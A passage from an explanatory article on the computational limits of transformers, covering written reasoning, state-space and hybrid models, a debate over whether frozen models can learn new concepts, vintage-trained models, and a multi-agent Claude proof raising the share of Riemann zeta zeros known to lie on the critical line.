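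| No limit | Everything that a computer can compute | Any program |

A logarithmic number of steps is very few, about 20 for an input of a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limit for this case was L, the class of problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They knew of no problem for which so few steps would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta lower that limit to TC0, so on their account a model with this little working gains nothing over a model that answers at once.

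The proofs showing that written working helps use simplified attention and a slightly altered network. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a 2026 proof covers the kind of attention that real models use, at least for the case without a limit.

To imitate a Turing machine, the model records at each written step only which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved, because the tape may be far too long to copy out every time. Suppose the machine wrote "a" in cell 0 and moved right, wrote "b" in cell 1 and moved right, then wrote "c" in cell 2 and moved left. To find the symbol now in front of the machine, the model adds up the moves (1 + 1 − 1 = 1), looks for the last time the machine was at cell 1, and finds that it wrote "b" there. Attention is well suited to this kind of lookup, but the method works only if the model can still read the whole record.

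### Why the window still matters

The proofs let the text grow forever, whereas a real context window has a fixed size. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for a million of them, the number of different texts that can fill the window is

100,000^1,000,000 = (10^5)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

Shorter texts add only about 0.001% to this number. If the model always picks the most probable token, the text in the window determines what will be in it next. A model that has not stopped must therefore repeat an earlier text after at most about 10^5,000,000 steps, and from then on it loops. Picking tokens at random can break the loop but does not increase the number of texts the window can hold. A Turing machine has no such bound, because its tape never runs out.

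No machine will ever run for that many steps, and a laptop's memory is finite too. The context window's small size matters more in practice. A token chosen from 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, so a million tokens hold about 2 megabytes, and an ordinary laptop has several thousand times as much main memory. Imitating a Turing machine also wastes this space, because it keeps a record of every step. A calculation of ten million steps would need at least ten times as many tokens as the window holds, even if the tape never held more than 20 symbols.

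In the cups example, software can get around this limit by deleting the old lines and keeping only the latest order and the remaining swaps. This fails when the state itself is larger than the window. Only external memory removes the bound in principle. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Schuurmans (2023) with an earlier proof for a transformer with such a memory. The model supplies the Turing machine's fixed rules, and the files serve as its tape. At each step the software gives the model one symbol and the machine's current state, and the model outputs a symbol to write, a new state and an instruction to move left or right. Even a very small window is enough. Using such a memory well in ordinary work, where nobody has written down the rules, is a different problem.

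### Networks that carry a state

If the trouble with transformers is that they have no state to carry forward, one might build a network that does. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba pass a list of numbers, h, from each token to the next:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the new token, and the matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ determine how much of the old state to keep and what to add. Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba can nevertheless solve only problems in TC0, so they cannot solve the cups puzzle at every length either, unless TC0 equals NC1. Because the update uses only multiplication and addition, developers can compute all the states in parallel during training, and a circuit of fixed depth can compute them too. S4 uses the same A at every step. Mamba's A multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, and the product of such factors is the same in any order. In the experiments,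 both models needed more layers for longer sequences, as transformers did.

Either of two design changes removes the limit. One adds a nonlinear function to every update, which turns the model into an ordinary recurrent network and makes it hard to train in parallel. The other lets A depend on the token and mix the numbers in the state with one another, which keeps most of the parallelism.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used the second method in a model with 7 billion parameters, or weights. A quarter of its layers use attention. The others are recurrent layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet, in which A is, apart from a factor for forgetting,

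A = I − 2βkkᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a list of numbers computed from the token, scaled to length one, and β lies between 0 and 1. The factor of 2 is what makes the difference. Take a state of two numbers, with k = (1, −1)/√2 and β close to 1. Without the 2, the update replaces both numbers with their average, and the difference between them is lost. With the 2, the numbers change places, just as two cups do.

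The team trained small networks of each type on short programs. When tracking variables through a series of swaps, a transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the programs got longer, while the hybrid and a purely recurrent network stayed close to perfect. When looking up one entry in a list, the transformer and the hybrid did well, but the recurrent network's accuracy fell to 68% for a list of 128 entries. A recurrent network has to fit everything it has read into a state of fixed size. In the full-sized model, that state takes about 1 megabyte per layer, whereas a common form of attention would store 128 megabytes per layer for a text of 32,000 tokens. Only the hybrid remained accurate when the task required both skills.

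Olmo Hybrid also learned faster than Olmo 3, a transformer of the same size with largely the same training. It reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, although 8 points of the 14-point difference came from a different method of adapting the model to long texts. It is unclear whether better state tracking explains these gains. Keeping track of variables ought to help with writing code, but the hybrid was slightly worse at it than Olmo 3 after the first and longest stage of training, and moved ahead only later. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the connection is not obvious, and hypothesize that a network able to represent more kinds of task also learns more of the small tasks hidden in its training text.

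### What current models can track

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) introduces StateBench, which measures how well models track state over long inputs. A model reads a list of assignments to variables and must give the final values. At the easiest of the four levels, each variable keeps its first value. At the second, new values replace old ones, so the model only has to find the latest. At the third, a variable changes relative to its own value, as in x = x + 5. At the hardest, variables swap values, as in the cups puzzle.

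Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on the two easier levels. Their scores fell to chance on the two harder levels once the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, or very roughly 700 to 4,300 assignments. Complexity theory cannot fully explain this, because the third level lies in TC0. The scores also don't show that the task is beyond a system built on these models. Written working for a few thousand assignments fits easily in a large context window, and a model that can run code could solve every level with a short program.

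The pretrained Olmo Hybrid, one of the open models in the study, did no better than chance on the hardest level at any sequence length, although its recurrent layers can in principle do the task. Much smaller networks with the same kind of layer learned the task when the researchers trained them on it directly, and could then handle sequences about ten times as long as those in training.

Real programs contain both easy and hard cases. The researchers measured how often changing a variable partway through could alter the result in a collection of Python functions. In many functions, a change at almost any step could alter the result, as at the harder levels of StateBench, while in many others almost no change could.

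### One long chain or many short ones

With a fixed number of tokens, a developer can have a model write one long chain of thought, or many short ones and take a vote on the answer. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a map puzzle. The model receives a list of connections between numbered points, in random order, and has to say which of two destinations is reachable from the starting point.

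They proved that a single chain can solve this puzzle if its length may grow as a fixed power of the map's size. A majority vote over chains of fixed length does barely better than a coin toss, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the map's size. The proof assumes that TC0 does not contain all of L, which is also unproved but widely believed. Each short chain is a computation in TC0, and the vote adds only one majority gate, so the combined computation is still in TC0.

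In their experiments, the maps had a series of junctions with detours and dead ends. One small transformer had learned to write only the shortest route. It could not compute far enough ahead to identify the right turn, and it succeeded about as often as random guessing at every junction. On a map with five stages, the chance of guessing right throughout is 1 in 768. A 90% chance of at least one success would take about 1,770 independent attempts, plus some way of recognising the successful one. A model that had learned to write out its whole search, including wrong turns, solved these maps in a single attempt. On a simpler map, three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters similarly needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than guessing, and voting did not help much with fewer tokens.

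Mirtaheri and colleagues found that once chains were long enough, running more attempts in parallel improved accuracy with less compute than lengthening the chains further. Each token also takes more compute in a long chain, because attention covers all the tokens before it. For problems where a single attempt has a fair chance and a computer can check the answer, many parallel attempts may be the best use of compute.

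The same distinction applies to groups of agents, so whether more agents can make up for the limits of one depends partly on what they read of each other's work. A hundred agents that work separately and then vote produce a hundred short chains. If each agent instead continues from what the previous one wrote, they in effect write one long chain, and can solve problems that none of them could finish within its own limit.

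### Whether training finds these methods, and what they cost

The theorems about written working prove that suitable weights exist, but training might still fail to find them. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a small transformer to write out its steps on the hard five-object puzzle. It became almost perfect on sequences a hundred times as long as its number of layers. Several modified transformers that did not write out their steps failed on long sequences. The researchers matched 90% of the neurons in the last layer's computation block of the successful network to particular states of the puzzle, which is good evidence that the network had learned the actual procedure.

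Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that the standard training method can find such a procedure, at least for a one-layer transformer. How well the procedure extends to longer problems depends on the puzzle. If only one action leads from any given state to another, as when someone moves the hand of a clock, a model trained on short sequences can solve much longer ones. Following a single cup is harder, because many rearrangements move it from position 2 to position 4. The model's attention is then less focused on the step it needs, and the model can handle sequences only a fixed number of times longer than those in training.

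Further training can extend this range. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, the model solves problems of one length, trains on its own solutions, and can then solve problems twice as long. But this changes the weights, so a fixed network cannot do it.

All this writing can take a very long time. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction lets a transformer determine whether a network of one-way streets connects two places if it writes a number of steps proportional to the square of the input length. For an input of 10,000 tokens, that is on the order of 100 million steps. Writing them at 100 tokens per second would take more than eleven days, while an ordinary program would finish in well under a second. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

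An agent that can run code avoids most of this work, since it can write a program once and let the computer run it. This works when the rules are explicit, as they are for cups and street maps. It helps less in a long negotiation, where the state is what each side knows and wants, and working out how each new message changes it takes judgment.

Mozer and colleagues consider written working inefficient, and object to it mainly when a model has to write down every small update that people make without noticing. They compare such a model to a reader who has to keep reminding himself how two characters in a novel are related. They would prefer recurrent networks that update an internal state as they read. But a network that can update its state in any way at all has to process its training text in sequence, which makes training much slower. They suggest training a model as an ordinary transformer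 first and adding the recurrence only at a late stage. Such a model could follow a long text with less writing, but using it would still not change its weights.

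## Whether a model can learn new concepts without changing its weights

A model that tracks cups or variables already knows what a swap is. People who enter a new field have to learn new concepts, which usually takes months. In 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that text in a context window cannot give a frozen model such concepts, however long the window is. He believes that a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights. If he is right, notes can hold an office's preferences and procedures, but a model that relies on notes could not found a new science, or even follow one founded after its training ended.

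### Imitating someone who learns

A deep Q network is a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error, adjusting its weights as it finds out which moves raise the score. Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches one learn Breakout over a million rounds, from random moves to skilled play, and trains to predict each next move. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes does not expect it to keep improving over another ten million moves and find strategies that the network never showed it, as a real learner can.

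To do that, the transformer would have to run the teacher's learning process inside its own activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes as it reads. An ideal imitator that could search every possible program would find the teacher's learning program and run it, but training a transformer searches only the computations that a transformer with fixed weights can perform. Byrnes grants that activations can mimic a few weight updates, but he doesn't think they can mimic millions that each build on the last. He argues that the only practical way to find out what a learner would know after millions of steps is to run the learner for that many steps, which is no longer imitation.

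Byrnes makes the same point about language models using the example of a man called Joe. A model can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month spent studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But Byrnes thinks it cannot imitate the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field missing from the training text. He adds that 10,000 passes of written reasoning would not change this, and that reinforcement learning could not teach the model to do it either.

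Some researchers have tried to show that a model can learn new concepts without changing its weights, using a method called algorithm distillation. They train a transformer on records of reinforcement-learning agents getting better at a task, freeze its weights, and test whether it gets better at tasks by itself. Byrnes objects that the transformer may have learned the solution instead of learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a video-game boss's weak point can then beat the boss in five minutes, but only because the friend has already found it. He suggested cutting off the records before the agents finish learning, to see whether the transformer goes on to beat their best score. A commenter who had offered one of these studies as a counterexample conceded that its graph did not show the transformer doing so.

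Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Although the training runs lasted only 50 steps, the frozen network kept learning successfully up to step 100. But the rule requires little more than a count and an average for each machine, so the network never had to form a concept.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

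Byrnes proposes a more direct test as a thought experiment. A developer removes linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, from the training text and trains a language model from scratch. The developer then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks into the context window. The model has to answer tricky questions that the books do not directly answer, and develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that it would fail. He also thinks it would not help to add the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject in the 1800s.

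His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A matrix A is a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers, a vector, into another. An eigenvector of A is a vector v, not all zeros, that A merely stretches or shrinks:

Av = λv

where λ is an ordinary number. If A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), it turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with λ = 3. It turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 0). The definition takes one line, but it means nothing to a reader who doesn't know how a matrix acts on a vector, and the explanation of that means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what a vector is.

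When the model reads the textbook, its lowest layers can use only the words themselves. Each higher layer can build on the results of the layers below it. The network can process many sentences at once, but this doesn't help when it has to understand one idea before the next. Byrnes thinks the model runs out of layers before it understands eigenvectors well enough to write a useful token about them.

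The model then writes a token anyway, and the next pass begins with the same weights. When the model processes the 72nd token, layer 4 cannot use what layer 7 computed at the 12th. The lower layers therefore can interpret the textbook no better than before, and they cannot interpret the model's own working either, because it uses the same unfamiliar terms.

A human student would not understand the book on first reading either. But her brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks both the book and her notes make sense to her. Byrnes adds that if she could send those notes back to herself before the course, they would not help much, because she would still need weeks to learn the concepts.

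The argument depends on how many layers each new idea needs, and Byrnes gives no measurement. If each idea needed two or three layers, an 80-layer network could build about thirty in a single pass, each on the last, which might cover a good part of a first course. If each needed twenty, the network would have room for only four. One participant who found Byrnes convincing spoke of about ten steps of concept formation. The example of Fred at the bank gives some support to the larger estimates, since Mozer and colleagues found that even the right sense of a familiar word emerges only in a network's upper layers.

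Byrnes also points out that models do best at self-contained tasks and at things people have done many times before, and fail more often in unusual private codebases whose parts depend on one another in ways the internet does not describe. A commenter replied that the same reasoning, ten years earlier, would have ruled out models doing programming tasks that take an expert eight hours, since these involve some learning too. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by combining familiar pieces, without learning anything new. That may be true, but a critic could say the same after any success by a model. The removal experiment has the advantage of defining beforehand what counts as new.

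### Explanations that a model writes for itself

The most detailed reply came from a commenter named Alex, who agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but thought later ones might pass it without changing their weights. Suppose the model's upper layers have worked out part of what a matrix does. The model can write this down in words it has already learned, for example that a matrix stretches and turns arrows. When it reads that sentence back, its lower layers can interpret it quickly, and the key-value cache at the final full stop can hold a compact version of the new idea, low enough in the stack for later tokens to use.

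On this view, a changed cache can do the work of changed weights. What a pass computes for a new token x can be written as

F(x ; θ, C)

where θ stands for the weights and C for the cache. Changing either one changes how the network responds to x. The two differ in how they get their contents. Training can adjust θ in whatever way reduces the error, whereas the network fills C in ordinary use by reading text with the weights it already has, so C can hold only what those weights can make of the text.

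Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes a method that is between the two. It trains a small cache for a text that many users will ask about, such as a company's codebase or a patient's record, and uses orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary reading would. This supports Alex's claim that a cache can store what training would otherwise put into the weights. It also supports Byrnes on another point, because a training algorithm fills the cache, not a model taking notes.

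Alex was not sure that ordinary training would teach a model to form such compact versions of new ideas, although the ability seems useful for predicting documents that introduce new concepts. Reinforcement learning could select for it. A model that is rewarded only at the end of a long task benefits from analogies that suit its knowledge, and from several explanations of an idea that later passes can select from. It also benefits from noticing when it has not understood a passage and looking for a better one. Alex admitted that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it.

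Byrnes replied that textbooks already explain what a matrix does, in words chosen by good teachers, and that the model's own written working serves only as additional textbook material for the next forward pass. He therefore thinks that no text exists from which the model could understand eigenvectors in a single pass. Alex still found it plausible that such a text would exist for some near-future model, though a little less so than before the exchange.

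Byrnes is right that a model cannot distinguish its own notes from a textbook within a single pass, but his test for those notes may be too strict. Each pass has to produce only one useful token, and many tokens in a long calculation require only one of the ideas. For instance, to calculate the first number in Av, the model needs only the rule for multiplying a row by a vector. Exercises can often be divided into such steps. It is much less clear how to divide the judgment that one conjecture is more promising than another, because that may draw on most of the subject at once. If so, a model with the textbooks could do well on the exercises and still fail when asked to extend the subject.

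Alex also questioned how much the answer matters. Automating AI research might not require a model to learn anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, because statistics, deep learning and the engineering of fast software already have well-developed concepts, which models learn in training. So Byrnes could be right about new sciences and AI research could still speed up. The limit would still matter for general intelligence, because the full range of human intellectual work includes founding new fields, even though few people do it.

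### One token at a time

By the end of the exchange, Alex and Byrnes agreed on how information moves through a transformer. Alex also accepted another commenter's description of it, in which a network with L layers that writes T tokens can perform up to about T × L successive steps, but whatever returns to the bottom layer between passes has to go through a token.

Each token carries at most about 16.6 bits, whereas a layer that represents each position with 8,000 16-bit numbers uses 128,000 bits, about 7,700 times as many. Alex thought models might get by with this narrow channel, while Byrnes thought they would not.

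Ten thousand tokens of notes can carry up to 166,000 bits, which is more than each of those lists of numbers holds, and a model that writes 100 tokens per second produces them in under two minutes. The narrow channel slows the transfer of information but does not block it. The more serious problem is that the network has to put a half-formed idea into words before it can work on it further, and some of the idea may be lost each time.

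Another participant asked what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's results for the previous token directly. An unfinished concept could then pass from token to token without being put into words. The fixed weights would contain only a rule for improving the concept, and the understanding itself would be in the activations. The same participant asked why written reasoning could not do the same job if this small design change would be enough, and was told that the two are very different. On this view, the main obstacle is how little information returns to the first layer, and a recurrent network could learn new concepts with its weights fixed. Byrnes doubts this as well. He accepts that a network carrying a state of a billion numbers could in principle imitate another learner's billion weights, but he does not believe that training would produce such a network or that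 anyone could afford to run it.

### Models that have read only old books

Nobody appears to have run the experiment of removing linear algebra from a model's training data. Linear algebra is used in physics, statistics, economics and computer graphics, so a developer would have to filter an enormous amount of text and then pay to train a large model that is worse than its competitors. Telling an existing model to ignore what it knows is not an adequate substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompting a current model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events.

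The closest experiments use "vintage" models, trained only on text from before a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their own, the largest they knew of, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They tested whether vintage models, with nothing about digital computers in their training text, could learn to program in Python from examples in the context window.

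In one experiment, pairs of vintage and modern models attempted the same short programming problems, with a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The two models in each pair had the same design, but the modern one had trained on the web, which contains a great deal of code. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. This rule is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a problem 63% of the time.

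Even so, the vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly and steadily with size. All their correct programs were simple one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions, but people were writing about ciphers and inverse operations long before 1931, so the model may have applied an old idea in a new notation.

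The result fits Byrnes's prediction better than Alex's hope, but it is weak evidence against either. The model is small by current standards. According to Hugging Face's *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, its context window holds only 2,048 tokens, or about three pages, so it could not have read a Python manual. Scanning errors in old books also hold such models back. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

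Later knowledge can also leak into the training data. Despite filtering, the model had still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so success on a supposedly new subject might only reflect leaked knowledge. A cutoff date is also a poor way to remove linear algebra, since Cayley published on matrices in the 1850s. A better subject for this model would be the theory of computation that began with Alan Turing's 1936 paper.

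Levine and colleagues planned to train a model at the level of GPT-3 by the summer of 2026. They estimated that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than those that now finish a day's programming work, and Alex's claim is about even more capable models.

Researchers built most other vintage models to study history or language. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including Ranke-4B, a set of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights and tested its grasp of language and its knowledge of 2,344 historical events. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a smaller model only on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a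 "hypertrophied lung". Byrnes would expect a model to fall back on familiar concepts like this, though a Victorian who had heard only the word "computer" might have done no better.

### Discovering a concept and being taught one

In Byrnes's experiment, the model gets a finished theory in a textbook. Hassabis has proposed a harder test, in which a model whose knowledge ends in 1911 would have to discover general relativity itself, as Einstein did by 1915.

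Early attempts have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla described the photoelectric effect to it, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the thought experiment about a lift that had led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and it mostly imitated the style of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena. Nearly all the physicists of 1900 missed these theories too, so the failure is weak evidence about whether a model could learn them from a good explanation.

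Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that invention and deduction require different abilities. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but that it has no way of arriving at those assumptions when there is little data to generalise from. However, current models have read about relativity many times, so deriving its consequences would not show that they can reason from concepts missing from their weights. Zahavy proposes grounding models in simulations of the physical world, which is different from letting their weights change with use.

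Changing a model's weights does not guarantee that it will find the right concept either. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues trained a model of orbital mechanics on data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from the data, but it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system. Mullainathan nevertheless sees small new abstractions in the AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

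Levine and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of providing material in context, because their modern models had seen far more code than the few functions in the vintage models' context. To separate the two, researchers would have to put a textbook in one vintage model's context window, train an identical copy on the same textbook, and give both the same unfamiliar problems. If both failed, the cause would probably be the model or the amount of material. Byrnes's explanation would gain support only if the trained copy did clearly better.

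## A result on the Riemann zeta function found by agents without shared memory

Small models trained on old books reveal little about what a leading model can do when it has room to reason and keep notes. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running on a current Claude model had proved a new result about the Riemann zeta function, and published an unusually detailed record of the work. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and most of the agents never saw the rest of the work. With this record, we can ask where the information needed for each step was stored.

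### The result

The Riemann zeta function turns one complex number into another. Its zeros, the inputs it turns into zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all of them, apart from an infinite set that is easy to describe, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane, called the critical line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie there. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

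In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Claude proved that at least 2/3 of the zeros at heights between T and 2T lie on the critical line in the limit as T grows. A better choice of test functions raises the bound to 0.6725. Even a proven share of 100% would not have settled the Riemann hypothesis, because exceptions could still make up a vanishing fraction of the infinitely many zeros. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that the result seems to provide one, but he sees no path from the method to the hypothesis. In November, Alpöge released a Lean-checked proof of the full hypothesis, which made the bound obsolete.

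The work began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It took two sessions and, by Anthropic's count, 31 million output tokens. That is about thirty times the capacity of a million-token context window, not counting what the agents read. All of the work could not have fit in a single call, so the agents had to drop most of it or pass it on in a shorter form.

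### One coordinator and sixty sub-agents

In the first session, roughly a thousand short-lived agents proposed ideas and tried to refute them. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. About ten days later, Sumner opened a new 54-hour conversation with a single Claude instance that acted as coordinator. According to Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, the coordinator did almost no mathematics and never went online. It launched separate Claude instances as sub-agents and gave each a written brief. The sub-agents could not see the conversation. Each had only its brief, the files it was told to read and whatever it looked up on the web. The two sub-agents that supplied the main ideas looked up nothing.

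Claude wrote this account of its own work from the logs, and no human edited it. Anthropic also published annotated transcripts of the two most important sub-agents in *How the one-half result was found*. The transcripts agree with the account on the decisive steps but leave out the agents' hidden reasoning.

A typical brief named a target, the mathematical objects to use and the earlier reports to read, and usually included the coordinator's forecast of the outcome. It also required a control, a function or number system that resembles the real one but for which the hypothesis is known to fail. An argument that worked equally well for the control had to be wrong. When a sub-agent finished, it sent back a short message, which the coordinator read, but the coordinator seldom read the underlying files.

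| Where information was | Who could use it | Size in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every agent | Everything Claude had learned in training |
| The coordinator's context | The coordinator | A conversation of 54 hours |
| Briefs | The sub-agent that received one | 6,135 characters for the agent that reached one half, 12,215 for the agent that reached two thirds |
| Final messages | The coordinator | 1,934 characters from the agent that reached two thirds |
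| Files | Any agent that opened them | 167 lines in that agent's finished report |

The software only partly enforced the isolation. It automatically sent sub-agents a list of the others in the session and a way to message them, but the agent that reached one half never contacted any. In a later proof run, Anthropic had agents post theorem statements and proofs to a shared graph, which is much closer to a common memory.

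The coordinator made sixty launches. Anthropic sorted them afterwards by what they turned out to be for:

| Outcome | Launches |
|---|---|
| Supplied the core ideas | 2 |
| Led nowhere or went unused | 30 |
| Helped the paper but lie outside the proof | 6 |
| Produced other results or tools | 7 |
| Checked results | 13 |
| Wrote the paper | 1 |
| Searched the literature | 1 |

Two of the thirty never ran, because Sumner interrupted the session two minutes after their launch. According to Anthropic's announcement, thirteen agents "contributed ideas" to the two core ones. That number appears to combine the six that helped the paper with the seven that produced something else. The detailed record shows far less exchange between the agents than the announcement suggests. The agent that reached one half read reports from only three of these thirteen, and the agent that reached two thirds read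 the opening of a report from a fourth, to avoid duplicating it.

### An obstruction that waited twelve hours

The coordinator opened thirteen lines of attack in the first half hour, and every one that ran failed. They failed for similar reasons, which Sumner took as progress. The coordinator disagreed, saying they had only rediscovered what experts already believed. It then listed six goals, ranging from a tool for rejecting bad ideas to the Riemann hypothesis, and Sumner told it to try them all at once.

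An agent labeled R4 took one of the hardest tasks, which was to construct a geometric object whose existence would imply the Riemann hypothesis. The construction required a quantity computed from the prime numbers to behave like a count, so it could never be negative. R4 found that the underlying density was negative on 20% to 40% of the interval it examined, and that a matrix built from that density had dozens to hundreds of negative eigenvalues. R4 reported that the construction had failed. The coordinator passed this on to Sumner and did nothing more with it for twelve hours.

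During that time the finding remained unused in R4's files and in the coordinator's context. About 21 hours into the session, Sumner asked for more ideas. The coordinator proposed seven, one of which was to use R4's obstruction. A theorem of Pontryagin, Krein and Langer concerns spaces in which some directions count as negative. If there are κ such directions, a suitable operator has at most κ pairs of non-real eigenvalues. Zeros off the critical line would correspond to such pairs, so a limit on the number of negative directions would also limit the number of zeros off the line.

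The theorem came from the model's weights. Pontryagin's name appears only once earlier in the logs, in an unrelated context, and no agent had downloaded anything about the theorem. R4's result came from that day's work, so it could not have been in the weights. The coordinator combined the two in its context window, the only place where both could be available together.

### One half

The coordinator gave the idea to an agent labelled E2 and told it to read R4's report, notes and code, along with two other agents' reports. E2 read them in a few minutes and, after 32 minutes of hidden reasoning, began writing notes in which it declared the proposed route empty. R4 had counted the negative eigenvalues of the wrong operator. With the right one, the count was zero in every range E2 could compute. The written hand-off had passed on a mistake, but E2 could find it because it had R4's code and notes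 as well as the conclusion.

An hour and a half later, E2 turned the question round and counted positive eigenvalues instead. It used a matrix whose entries one can compute either from the zeros or from the primes. Any zeros off the line come in pairs, at the same height on either side. Let N be the number of zeros in the range, n the number of different zeros on the line, p the number of pairs off it, and n₊ the number of positive eigenvalues. A zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue. A pair off the line also adds at most one, although it counts as two zeros. So

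n₊ ≤ n + p and N ≥ n + 2p

and therefore

n ≥ 2n₊ − N

A calculation with the primes shows that, in suitable units, the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. Any list of numbers with these two totals has at least N² / (4N/3) = 3N/4 positive members. Hence n ≥ 2 × 3N/4 − N = N/2, so at least half the zeros lie on the line.

The brief named the matrix and the goal of proving that a fixed share of zeros lie on the line, but it pointed E2 towards negative eigenvalues. A text search of the files E2 read found no argument of this kind either. E2 knew the standard tools from training and combined them in its own context over three and a half hours. It then wrote the argument to a file for other agents to attack, listing "Too strong to be new" as its first reason for doubt.

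### Referees that had not seen the work

The coordinator told Sumner that it expected the result to be wrong. Within ten minutes it had launched three referees, telling each to try to refute a different part of the argument without reading the others' reports. One referee tested the method on hundreds of invented zeros off the line, and the method never wrongly counted any as being on it. The same referee found a gap in the write-up and proposed a repair, which a later agent made rigorous. Another agent rederived the calculation from the primes without having read E2's proof.

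Here the lack of shared memory was an advantage. A new instance of Claude could referee the proof with no memory of writing it, which a mathematician who had spent the night on it could not do the next morning. But the referees had the same weights as the author, so they could also have the same blind spots. The coordinator noted that only instances of Claude had checked the result and that it needed a human expert. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians later studied the proof, that the number theorists Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper, and that Claude and an Anthropic employee formalized the proof in Lean.

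The agents relied on training for leads to related work and searched the literature for what they couldn't recall. E2 remembered the names of four mathematicians whose work seemed close, but no titles. The referees searched for the names and found a 2024 paper that contained the necessary formula for the sum of the squares. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic updated its post to also credit earlier work by another mathematician, Aryan.

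Some information was lost between agents. The coordinator credited the repair to the agent that had made it rigorous, although the logs show that another agent had proposed it, and the error went into the draft paper. The literature agent had also saved a note that, if the Riemann hypothesis holds, at least 5/6 of the zeros are distinct. The coordinator needed this figure about four hours later but had never opened the file, so it derived the figure again, which took only a few lines. If the note had recorded a week of experiments, leaving it unread would have wasted far more work.

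### Two thirds, and a run that stopped halfway

Sumner asked the coordinator to guess his next request. It guessed that he would ask to raise one half to two thirds, and three minutes later he made exactly that request. Two thirds was a natural target because Hugh Montgomery had reached it in 1973 for a related count by assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

The coordinator asked one agent to look for better test functions and another, E2-pairs, to make better use of the structure of the pairs. The brief for E2-pairs contained Montgomery's argument and a correct account of what E2's method had lost by comparison. In the same brief, the coordinator recommended looking at sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues and predicted that the approach that eventually worked would fail because of how nearby zeros affect one another.

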